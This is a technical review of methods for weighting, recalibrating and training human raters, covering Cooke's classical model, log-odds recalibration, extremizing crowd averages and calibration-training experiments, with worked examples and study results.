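The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts mainly by their calibration. Government agencies and companies have used it to combine experts' estimates of quantities such as sea-level rise and the risk of volcanic eruptions. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe it as the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their estimates, but also as fairly demanding.

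Each expert answers about ten gold items from their field, along with the questions of real interest. For each quantity, they typically give a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value that has a 95% chance of being high enough. These three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the weight of expert e as

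wₑ = Cₑ × Iₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

where C is the calibration score, I is the informativeness score and α is a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The calibration score comes from a statistical test. Let N be the number of gold items, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The test statistic is

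r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and C is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of r at least this large by chance. It falls very quickly. Suppose that an expert answers ten gold items, and that the true values inside the 5%-to-95% range fall as evenly as possible on either side of the middle value. If one true value lies outside the range, C is about 0.68. If two lie outside at each end, it is 0.10, and if three lie outside at each end, it is 0.002.

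Informativeness measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a very wide reference range. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles it. Within a panel, informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Experts therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Cooke describes three ways to set the cut-off, α. Analysts can choose the α that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can use a fixed value such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set α so low that every expert gets some weight. In another version of the model, analysts score informativeness separately for each question, so experts can reduce their own weight on a question by giving a wider range.

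Cooke rejects the Brier score as a basis for weights because it mixes calibration with other qualities. In Cooke's example, a badly miscalibrated rain forecaster scores better than a perfectly calibrated one who uses the same probabilities equally often.

Developers could adapt the model to yes-or-no questions by testing whether raters are right as often as they claim. A rater who claims 99% confidence and gets 14 of 20 gold items right would have a calibration score of almost zero and lose all weight. This works well in the four-rater example, because the fourth rater's vote should never decide the verdict anyway. But it would waste the votes of Rater A, who also claims 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time. Those votes deserve as much weight as the votes of any other rater with that accuracy.

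### Does the classical model beat equal weights?

Weights that fit the gold items well may do worse on new questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well Cooke's model performs on questions not used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Clemen removed one gold item at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing item. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result at least as good as which would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, but none after expanding the set to 40.

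Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen had raised, but has since argued that removing one item at a time is biased against the model. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the removed item.

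The coin example overstates the problem because it assumes an exactly even split. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin can produce, removing one toss at a time gives an unbiased estimate of how weights based on the remaining tosses would perform on a new toss. Part of the loss in the example is real and comes from setting weights with too little data.

Later tests held out more items at a time and favoured Cooke's weights. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every way of dividing the gold items in 62 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 gold items. They set the weights on 80% of the gold items and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies, a result that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49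 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* and reported that Cooke's weights did better in 42.

These wins are on the product of calibration and informativeness, which the weights are also designed to reward. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the held-out items, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke's weights won on the combined score because they produced much narrower ranges. The difference in calibration is small, but with ten gold items only two remain for testing, so the test could easily miss serious miscalibration. Cooke co-wrote both of the newer analyses.

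A test that needs no held-out items gives better evidence that experts really differ. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each gold item among the members of a panel, which removes any lasting differences between people, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

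The advantage of Cooke's weights depends heavily on how well calibrated the best expert is. In panels where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score was on average 2.1 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels. In all these studies, specialists gave numerical ranges, so the results are only indirect evidence about raters who choose between two answers.

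### Errors that all raters share

Positive weights cannot correct a mistake that every rater makes. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest judgments, so if every rater gives the right answer a 30% chance, the average is also 30%. Adding the raters' log-odds instead makes the error worse, because it combines many mildly wrong judgments into one confidently wrong answer.

Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time overall, but that one item in ten is misleading. Each rater is right on 87% of the ordinary items and 17% of the misleading ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. When five raters all agree, the log-odds rule gives their answer a 99.9% chance of being right, but the true figure is 92%. The majority of five is right 89% of the time, compared with 94% if all errors were independent. Adding more raters can raise the majority's accuracy only to 90%,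 because the majority of a large group gets nearly every misleading item wrong.

Correlation also limits the value of extra raters when they give numerical estimates. If the errors of n equally good raters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no group, however large, is worth more than five. A developer may gain more from adding one rater with a different background than from improving the weights given to similar raters.

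In *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Hegeman and Trueblood studied a task on which people share a strong bias. They cite earlier work in which people judged AI-generated White faces correctly only 31.5% of the time, because the faces looked more real than photographs. Averaging many people's judgments failed, and giving more weight to accurate people helped only somewhat. Correcting each person's judgments with a formula worked well, even though they fitted it on only 32 images. Unlike positive weights, a formula can reverse a judgment that is usually wrong, but the gold items used to fit it have to include the kind of image that misleads people.

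### When equal weights are safer

With few gold items, noise in the estimated weights can do more harm than the weighting does good. Suppose three raters are each right 75% of the time. A simple majority is then the best rule and is right 84% of the time. A developer who doesn't know this gives each rater ten gold items and calculates log-odds weights, adding one right and one wrong answer to each record so that a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite weight. A rater who gets nine right has almost five times the weight of one who gets six right, although they are equally good. About half the time, one rater outweighs the other two and decides alone. The group's accuracy falls to about 79%, so weighting loses more than half of the benefit of having three raters.

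With 100 gold items each, one rater would outweigh the other two only about 1% of the time, and the weights would reduce accuracy very little. They would improve accuracy if the raters differed as much as the group with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, where the right weights add about 7 percentage points.

Cut-offs make the noise worse, because a small change in the data can remove a rater entirely. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 gold items, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 items. Only eight experts ever received weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which three items were left out.

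Choosing good raters and weighting them equally is a reasonable compromise. Budescu and Chen tried this with professional forecasts of European inflation. An equal-weight average of the six best contributors scored 62.6, compared with 61.0 when everyone with a positive contribution was weighted by that contribution, and 57.9 for a plain average of all forecasters. They found the best group size by comparing results afterwards, so 62.6 is probably somewhat too high. Groups of fewer than three forecasters did worse than the plain average.

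A developer can also shrink each rater's measured accuracy towards the group average before calculating weights, using the same formula as for overconfidence. The weights then start out almost equal and move apart only as raters answer more gold items. Suppose raters average 75% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who gets 9 of 10 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 77% and a weight of 1.20, barely above the 1.10 of an average rater. Someone who gets 90 of 100 right has an estimated accuracy of 84% and a weight of 1.63.

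## Correcting stated confidence instead of discounting the rater

If a rater is right 80% of the time when claiming 99% certainty, a developer can treat each 99% as 80% and keep using the rater's answers. In this process, called recalibration, the developer uses gold items to measure how often the rater is right at each level of stated confidence, then replaces the stated confidence with the measured accuracy.

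Rater A from the first section fits this description, and the correction lowers A's Brier score from 0.196 to 0.160, which is better than Rater B's 0.170. But A's corrected confidence is 80% on every item, so it can't show which answers are more likely to be right, while B's confidence still identifies a subset that are 90% right.

### The usual formula

Researchers often correct probabilities on the log-odds scale:

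log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

On this scale, 50% is 0 and 99% is 4.6. If b is 0, values of a below 1 move probabilities towards 50%, and values above 1 move them towards 0% or 100%. With b = 0 and a = 0.285, a value from research on training raters, a stated 99% becomes about 79%, 90% becomes 65% and 80% becomes 60%. On two-choice items, the formula with b = 0 is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

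The meaning of b depends on which probability the raters give. If they state the probability that an output is harmful, a negative b corrects a habit of seeing harm too often. If they state the probability that their own answer is right, a negative b lowers their confidence at every level.

The developer fits a and b with an ordinary logistic regression, which finds the values that make the outcomes on the gold items most likely. Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the developer must first replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. A rater who always states the same confidence gives too little information to determine both a and b. For Rater A, any pair with 4.6a + b = 1.39 turns 99% into 80%, and setting b to 0 gives a = 0.30.

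This correction changes only the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. If a is positive, the answers keep their order, so resolution and AUROC stay the same. The best Brier score any correction can reach without changing the order is therefore uncertainty minus resolution.

When a question has more than two options, the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. If a rater gives each of four options 25%, the formula with a = 0.285 and b = 0 turns each into 42%, for a total of 169%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that if a correction depends only on the stated number, and both the stated and the corrected numbers obey the laws of probability, the correction can't change anything. A developer can get around this by rescaling the corrected numbers to add up to 100%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic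 forecasts to improve their accuracy*, adapt the formula so that the probability it leaves unchanged is an equal share for each option, such as 25% for four options, instead of 50%.

### Correcting compared with discounting

Correcting and discounting have the same result for a rater whose confidence never varies. In the earlier example of four raters, one claimed 99% confidence but was right 70% of the time. Reading that 99% as 70% gives the rater a log-odds weight of 0.85, the same weight they would get based on their true accuracy.

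The two methods differ when a rater's confidence varies. Suppose Rater D states 99% confidence on half the items and gets 90% of those right, then states 90% confidence on the rest and gets 50% of those right. D works with two raters who each have a 70% chance of being right on any item, and all three err independently. The developer combines their answers with log-odds weights and settles ties with a coin flip.

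| How the developer treats Rater D | Group's answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Takes D's confidence at face value | 70% |
| Drops D | 70% |
| Gives D one weight, based on overall accuracy | 78.4% |
| Corrects D's confidence on each item | 80% |

The formula with a = 0.92 and b = −2.01 corrects D's confidence almost exactly. It raises the group's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points compared with a single weight, but the developer can also use it to identify which half of D's answers to send to someone else.

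Weights alone also leave the group's combined confidence badly calibrated. Singer and colleagues tested a method that gives raters more weight the more often they agree with the majority. Across 39 sets of human labels, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of vote shares only from 12.0% to 10.7%.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for correcting every judge on a panel instead of keeping only the most accurate ones. If the developer knows each judge's error rates, adding a judge never worsens the expected score of the best combined probability. This holds even for judges who are usually wrong, because their votes get negative log-odds weights.

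Li's experiments used AI judges. On all four benchmarks, correcting the combined verdict of all the judges produced better probabilities than correcting that of the five most accurate. However, the reported errors are implausibly small. On one benchmark, the full panel's average logarithmic loss was 0.016. A wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, so almost 98% of the verdicts would have to be right, but the panel was right only 73.9% of the time before correction. Rescaling probabilities should not normally add so much accuracy. A possible explanation is that nearly all the correct answers had the same label, which the formula could learn. The theoretical argument still holds, but it ignores cost, and a developer who pays human raters may prefer a few good ones.

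Correction requires stated probabilities and gold items. A developer who has only yes-or-no answers can still weight raters by accuracy, and the Dawid-Skene method does this without gold items.

### A field experiment with rare cases

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested correction on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts (immature cells).

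People tend to miss rare things. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts. The majority vote of seven students missed even more, because majority voting tends to increase the error rate when each voter is wrong more than half the time.

In the field experiment, 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts. One image in three was a gold item, and participants learned the right answer after each one. Epping and colleagues varied whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability that the cell was a blast, and whether 20% or 50% of the gold items showed blasts.

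The researchers then corrected the probabilities in two steps. They first fitted a formula for each worker on that worker's gold items and averaged the corrected probabilities of nine workers for each image. They then fitted a second formula to the crowd averages on the gold items. The table shows the results when 20% of the gold items were blasts, with 50% as the cut-off for calling a cell a blast.

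| Crowd labels | Blasts missed | False alarms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes votes | 28% | Under 3% | In between |
| Average stated probability | Between 9% and 28% | Under 3% | In between |
| Average after correcting each worker | About 55% | Under 3% | Highest |
| Average after correcting each worker, then the crowd | About 9% | About 3% | Lowest |

Correcting workers without correcting the crowd produced the worst-calibrated labels. It also raised individual workers' average miss rate from 35–40% to almost 60%, while lowering their false alarm rate from 10–15% to about 3%. When half the gold items were blasts, misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced, and correcting individual workers made little difference to either. Correcting both the workers and the crowd again produced the best-calibrated labels.

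Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The networks mostly had the same strengths and weaknesses as their labels. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, the networks trained on labels with both corrections missed the fewest blasts. They also had by far the lowest ECE, and those trained on labels with only worker-level correction had the highest. Networks trained on yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in their labels. But every kind of network was less well calibrated than its training labels, so a developer would need to check the trained model's calibration too.

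The study did not test a crowd-level correction on its own, so the worker-level step may have been unnecessary. It may even have done harm, because there was little data on each worker. A worker who labeled the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 gold items, and in the 20% condition only about 13 of those were blasts.

### Why averages often need to be more extreme

Even perfect worker-level corrections could have produced poor crowd labels, because the average of well-calibrated probabilities is usually too cautious. Suppose that 20% of cells are blasts. Each rater independently gives a 60% probability of blast to six in ten blasts and one in ten other cells, and 10% to everything else. These raters are perfectly calibrated, but the average of nine raters exceeds 50% only if at least eight of them say 60%, so their average misses 93% of the blasts.

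If four of the nine raters say 60%, the average is 32%, but the cell has an 85% chance of being a blast if the raters err independently. A crowd-level formula fitted to gold items can correct for this. Treating an average of 32% or more as a blast would reduce misses to 10%, with false alarms on 0.8% of non-blast cells. The actual labels in the experiment followed a similar pattern. In one example, about 75% of the images with worker-corrected averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

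Applying the same formula to each person can work well when the two answers are equally common. Hegeman and Trueblood used equal numbers of real and AI-generated faces, and corrected each person's judgments before averaging them. With equal numbers, an average that is too close to 50% usually still falls on the correct side of it. They also measured accuracy, which excess caution alone doesn't reduce.

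The average of several raters' stated probabilities can be too cautious even if every rater is overconfident. Suppose that ten independent raters each state 80% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and that seven say yes and three say no. The average probability of yes is 62%, but the true probability is 97%, because there are four more yes votes than no votes and each extra yes adds 0.85 to the log-odds. The average should therefore be raised, even though each rater's stated confidence should be lowered to 70%.

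How far to move the average depends on how much information the raters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and two people each see it land heads. Each should give a 2/3 probability that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5, which is what the formula gives with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The two stated probabilities are the same in both cases, so the developer has to know how much information the raters share or learn *a* from gold items. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that an average needs little adjustment when the forecasts come from close collaborators and a lot when they come from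 very different sources.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two other reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), which Han and Budescu summarize. Errors near the ends of the scale mostly go toward the middle, since someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only 2 points but downwards by much more. People also give less extreme probabilities when they know they lack information that others may have. Baron and colleagues found that averages of experts' forecasts needed less adjustment than those of non-experts, and that medians needed less than means. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, points out that their method is a special case of the log-odds formula.

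Single forecasts often need the opposite treatment. Han and Budescu calculated the best value of *a* for each of about 30,000 forecasts by professional economists. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for economic growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so most inflation and unemployment forecasts were too extreme. They fitted each value after the outcome was known, so these figures do not show how well a correction would work on new forecasts.

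A developer also can't safely borrow a value of *a* from another project. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed value of √3 (about 1.73) on averaged forecasts from language models, which tend to hedge. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Moving an average away from 50% can be the wrong direction altogether. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, consider people who start from a shared belief, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true. If their separate evidence lowers the average to 60%, that evidence counts against the statement, but a correction with a = 2 and b = 0 raises the average to 69%. Peker and Wilkening instead move the average away from the shared starting point:

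log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(average) + γ × [log-odds(average) − log-odds(starting point)]

With γ = 1, the 60% becomes 49%. Asking people to predict the average answer of others, as well as give their own, provides an estimate of the starting point. In the blood cell example, the starting point is the 20% share of blasts, so an average of 32% is above it and should be raised, because it is evidence for a blast. A crowd-level formula with both a and b can make this adjustment, but one that only moves averages away from 50% would lower the 32% and cause more blasts to be missed.

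### When correction fails

Correction helps little if a rater's confidence contains no information. In the earlier experiment with children's sketches, for example, the best correction would change every stated confidence to 53%, which is accurate but barely better than a coin flip.

Correcting a rater's stated confidence using too few gold items can add more error than it removes. Consider a rater who is right 80% of the time and always states the same confidence. If the developer replaces that confidence with the rater's share of right answers on n gold items, chance errors in the share add 0.8 × 0.2/n to the Brier score on average. Leaving the confidence alone adds the square of the rater's overconfidence. The correction therefore improves the average score only if the rater is more than 8 percentage points overconfident with 25 gold items, or more than 4 points with 100.

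The developer can reduce this problem by fitting one formula for all raters, or by shrinking each rater's values of a and b towards the group's. Han and Budescu cite a study of forecasters in which fitting individual differences improved the results only slightly.

A formula can also become outdated when the work changes. Kadane and Fischhoff warn that correction could raise judgments that it should lower, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It can also lower judgments that it should raise. Suppose a rater states 72% confidence on hard items and is right on 60%, so the developer fits a = 0.43 with b = 0. On easier items, the rater states 85% and is right on 90%. The formula turns the 85% into 68%, so confidence that was 5 points too low is now 22 points too low.

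A known change in the mix of cases is easier to correct for, provided that raters respond to each kind of case as before. If half of the gold items are harmful but only 20% of real outputs are, the developer can add ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, to b. Epping and colleagues didn't make this adjustment when they applied the formulas from their balanced gold items to a set of images of which 20% showed blasts, so those labels could probably have been even better calibrated.

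Raters who learn about the correction may change what they report. With a = 0.285 and b = 0, a rater who wants more influence could raise the corrected figure from 79% to 88% by saying 99.9% instead of 99%. A conscientious rater might instead start saying 80% where they used to say 99%. The formula would then correct the same overconfidence twice, turning the 80% into 60%. Paying raters by the Brier score of the probabilities they state, before any correction, discourages exaggeration but does not prevent double correction, so the developer also needs to refit the formula regularly on recent gold items.

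## Training raters to know when they are wrong

Training can teach raters which of their answers are likely to be wrong, which a formula cannot do. If training only lowers their confidence in general, a formula could adjust their stated confidence just as well. For example, Rater A always claims 99% certainty but is right 80% of the time. If A learns to say 80% instead, A's Brier score improves to 0.160, the same as after recalibration. If A instead learns to sort the answers into two halves, says 95% on one half and 65% on the other, and is right that often on each, the score improves to 0.138. The developer can then also send the doubtful half to someone else.

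Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) observed that people are right more often when they state higher confidence, so people have some sense of when they are wrong. Overconfidence may come mainly from turning a feeling of certainty into a number, and Koriat and colleagues thought training might correct that. If so, training changes the numbers but not the feeling, much like a formula that corrects the numbers afterward. Training would be more useful than a formula if it also changed the feeling, because raters act on the feeling before anyone sees their numbers, for example when they decide whether to reread an answer or override a model.

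### Personal feedback

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general knowledge questions. After each session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes going through the person's results with them, including a calibration graph, the Brier score and a figure for overconfidence. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. Such fast learning suggests that people were adjusting their general level of confidence, since one graph is enough to show them that their probabilities are too high but can't show which questions they tend to get wrong.

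In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) asked people to forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not affect discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Another group received feedback on its discrimination and did not improve on any measure. A forecaster who learns that their discrimination is poor still doesn't know what to look for to improve it.

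*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared feedback on calibration with teaching about art history. Stone and Opel showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then received graphs of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice that stressed avoiding extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history and practised on 20 slides, and a third had no training. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. Half the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, to test whether training helped on hard slides without doing harm on easy ones.

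| Before → after | Personal feedback | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Accuracy, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
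| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Personal feedback lowered average confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, which left people slightly underconfident on the easy slides. It did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved accuracy and discrimination on the hard slides, but it also made people more confident. On the easy slides their confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by only 7.

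Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training. However, they measured discrimination as forecasters do, so the measure includes how much people know about art. The lecture may have taught students to recognize a Renaissance painting without making them any better at noticing their own mistakes. The figures for hard slides are also less informative because, with 50 slides spread over as many as 11 levels of probability, someone with no discrimination could score about 0.05 by chance.

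### Courses for analysts and forecasters

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and combines videos with six tests and feedback. It teaches people to check their stated confidence in an answer by imagining two games with the same $1,000 prize. In one game they win if their answer is right, and in the other they spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they would rather bet on their answer, and lower it if they would rather spin the wheel. The course also teaches them to assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

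Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a particular city's population. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence in general rather than teaching them to monitor their judgments better. A developer that had tested only the ranges would have concluded that the course had worked well.

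Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other, which Kelly and Mandel took as further evidence against a general gain in self-monitoring. That evidence is weak because a 20-question test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from chance alone, which could hide a real link between the two improvements. The study also had no group that took both tests without the course, so practice may explain some of the change.

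The largest trial took place in the Good Judgment Project. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of online training. The training covered probabilities, the use of similar past events, averaging several opinions and the danger of overconfidence, and included a quiz with feedback on confidence.

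| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training halved overconfidence, and the benefit did not fade during the nine-month forecasting year. But the reduction was only 2.3 points, because these well-educated volunteers were already well calibrated. Most of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from slightly higher accuracy.

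Training did not eliminate false certainty. Forecasters were completely certain of 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Both trained and untrained groups showed this drop in accuracy near 100% confidence.

Forecasters also saw their Brier scores throughout the year, which may have helped the training last. Moore and colleagues cannot tell how much the scores helped, because every group received them. Scores and experience alone do not seem to have improved calibration, since people with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one.

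A Brier score also gives raters little idea of what to change. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence* (2025), Martin and Mandel report that feedback from a scoring rule had no benefit. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites this result and a 1994 study as evidence that neither scoring rules nor learning the right answer after each question improves calibration. But Kelly and Mandel list several studies in which learning the right answers helped, and one in which people overcorrected and became underconfident.

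Software can replace the trainer who explains each person's results. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) tested automated personal feedback in two experiments, one on predicting baseball games. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2024) describes training built into an app. Automation saves the trainer's time, but estimating how miscalibrated a person is still takes just as many answers, often 100 or more.

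### Can feedback improve discrimination?

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues claim that feedback can help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They trained 61 Mechanical Turk workers in eight sessions of 270 trials. In each trial, workers chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the brightness to keep each worker's accuracy at about 75%, so changes in accuracy could not explain changes in how well workers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. After every 27 trials, 29 workers earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other 32 earned points for handling harder images.

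Carpenter and colleagues tested the workers before and after training, on the brightness task and a memory task they had not practised. Workers who received feedback on confidence improved their confidence scores on both tasks. Their efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) also rose, which suggests better discrimination. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the gain in efficiency carried over to the memory task.

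The confidence scores alone are weak evidence of discrimination. Each was one minus the Brier score, with ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 treated as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At 75% accuracy, a worker who rated every answer 2 would average 0.64, and one who rated every answer 3 would average 0.81. Workers could therefore raise their scores on both tasks by choosing higher numbers, and average confidence did rise sharply.

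Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, argue that the gain in efficiency may not be real either. Someone who guesses between two images has a 50% chance of being right, so workers in the first test would have used 1 for a guess. In training, the points system treated 1 as certainty of being wrong, which gave workers a reason to move most of their ratings to the top two levels of the scale. People may find it easier to use two levels consistently than four, so measured efficiency could rise without workers getting better at recognizing their errors. The first test also offered no points for good ratings, so the rewards in training may have changed how workers used the scale.

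The timing of the improvement supports this criticism. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that confidence jumped between the last five trials of the first test and the first five trials of training. From the first training session to the final test, efficiency did not rise significantly more in the group given feedback on their confidence than in the other group. The data were about 3.7 times as probable if training made no difference over that period as if it did.

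Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%. They planned to stop recruiting once the data were at least five times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. After 18 participants, the data favoured no effect by at least that margin. The sample was small, and they compared it with the original control group instead of recruiting a new one.

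Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They simulated a general rise in confidence and found that it lowered measured efficiency, whereas efficiency rose in their experiment. But a simple shift in the ratings may not capture what happens when people use fewer confidence levels more consistently. The critics have the stronger case on this experiment, though a replication with 18 people cannot establish that discrimination is impossible to train.

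Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, report more positive results from 46 articles with 5,618 participants. Training raised metacognitive efficiency by an average of 0.62 standard deviations and metacognitive sensitivity by 0.33. However, the kinds of training varied widely, from mindfulness to classroom lessons for children, and one of the articles is the disputed experiment by Carpenter and colleagues. A developer can tell little from the averages about what a few hours of feedback would do for adult raters.

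### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI system express uncertainty. Three hundred novices studied 40 example images of white blood cells, then judged the probability that each of 100 new cells was a blast, seeing the right answer after each judgment. They then judged another 100 cells, but saw an AI system's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI, and the main analysis used 120 of these judgments. A better Brier score in this phase raised their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

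The AI system was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. The system had learned from human probability judgments, so its probabilities were much more cautious than its accuracy justified. One group saw these cautious probabilities. A second saw recalibrated ones, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the AI's answer, "blast" or "non-blast".

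The table compares judgments before and after exposure to the AI. The slope is the *a* in the usual recalibration formula, so a slope below 1 means probabilities are too extreme.

| | Cautious probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Calibration error after | 0.041 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Slope before | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
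| Slope after | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Before seeing the AI, people in all three groups gave probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more, on almost half the cells. The recalibrated AI's probabilities were even more extreme, so they gave people no example of caution. The cautious AI's probabilities did provide an example, although they matched its actual reliability less closely.

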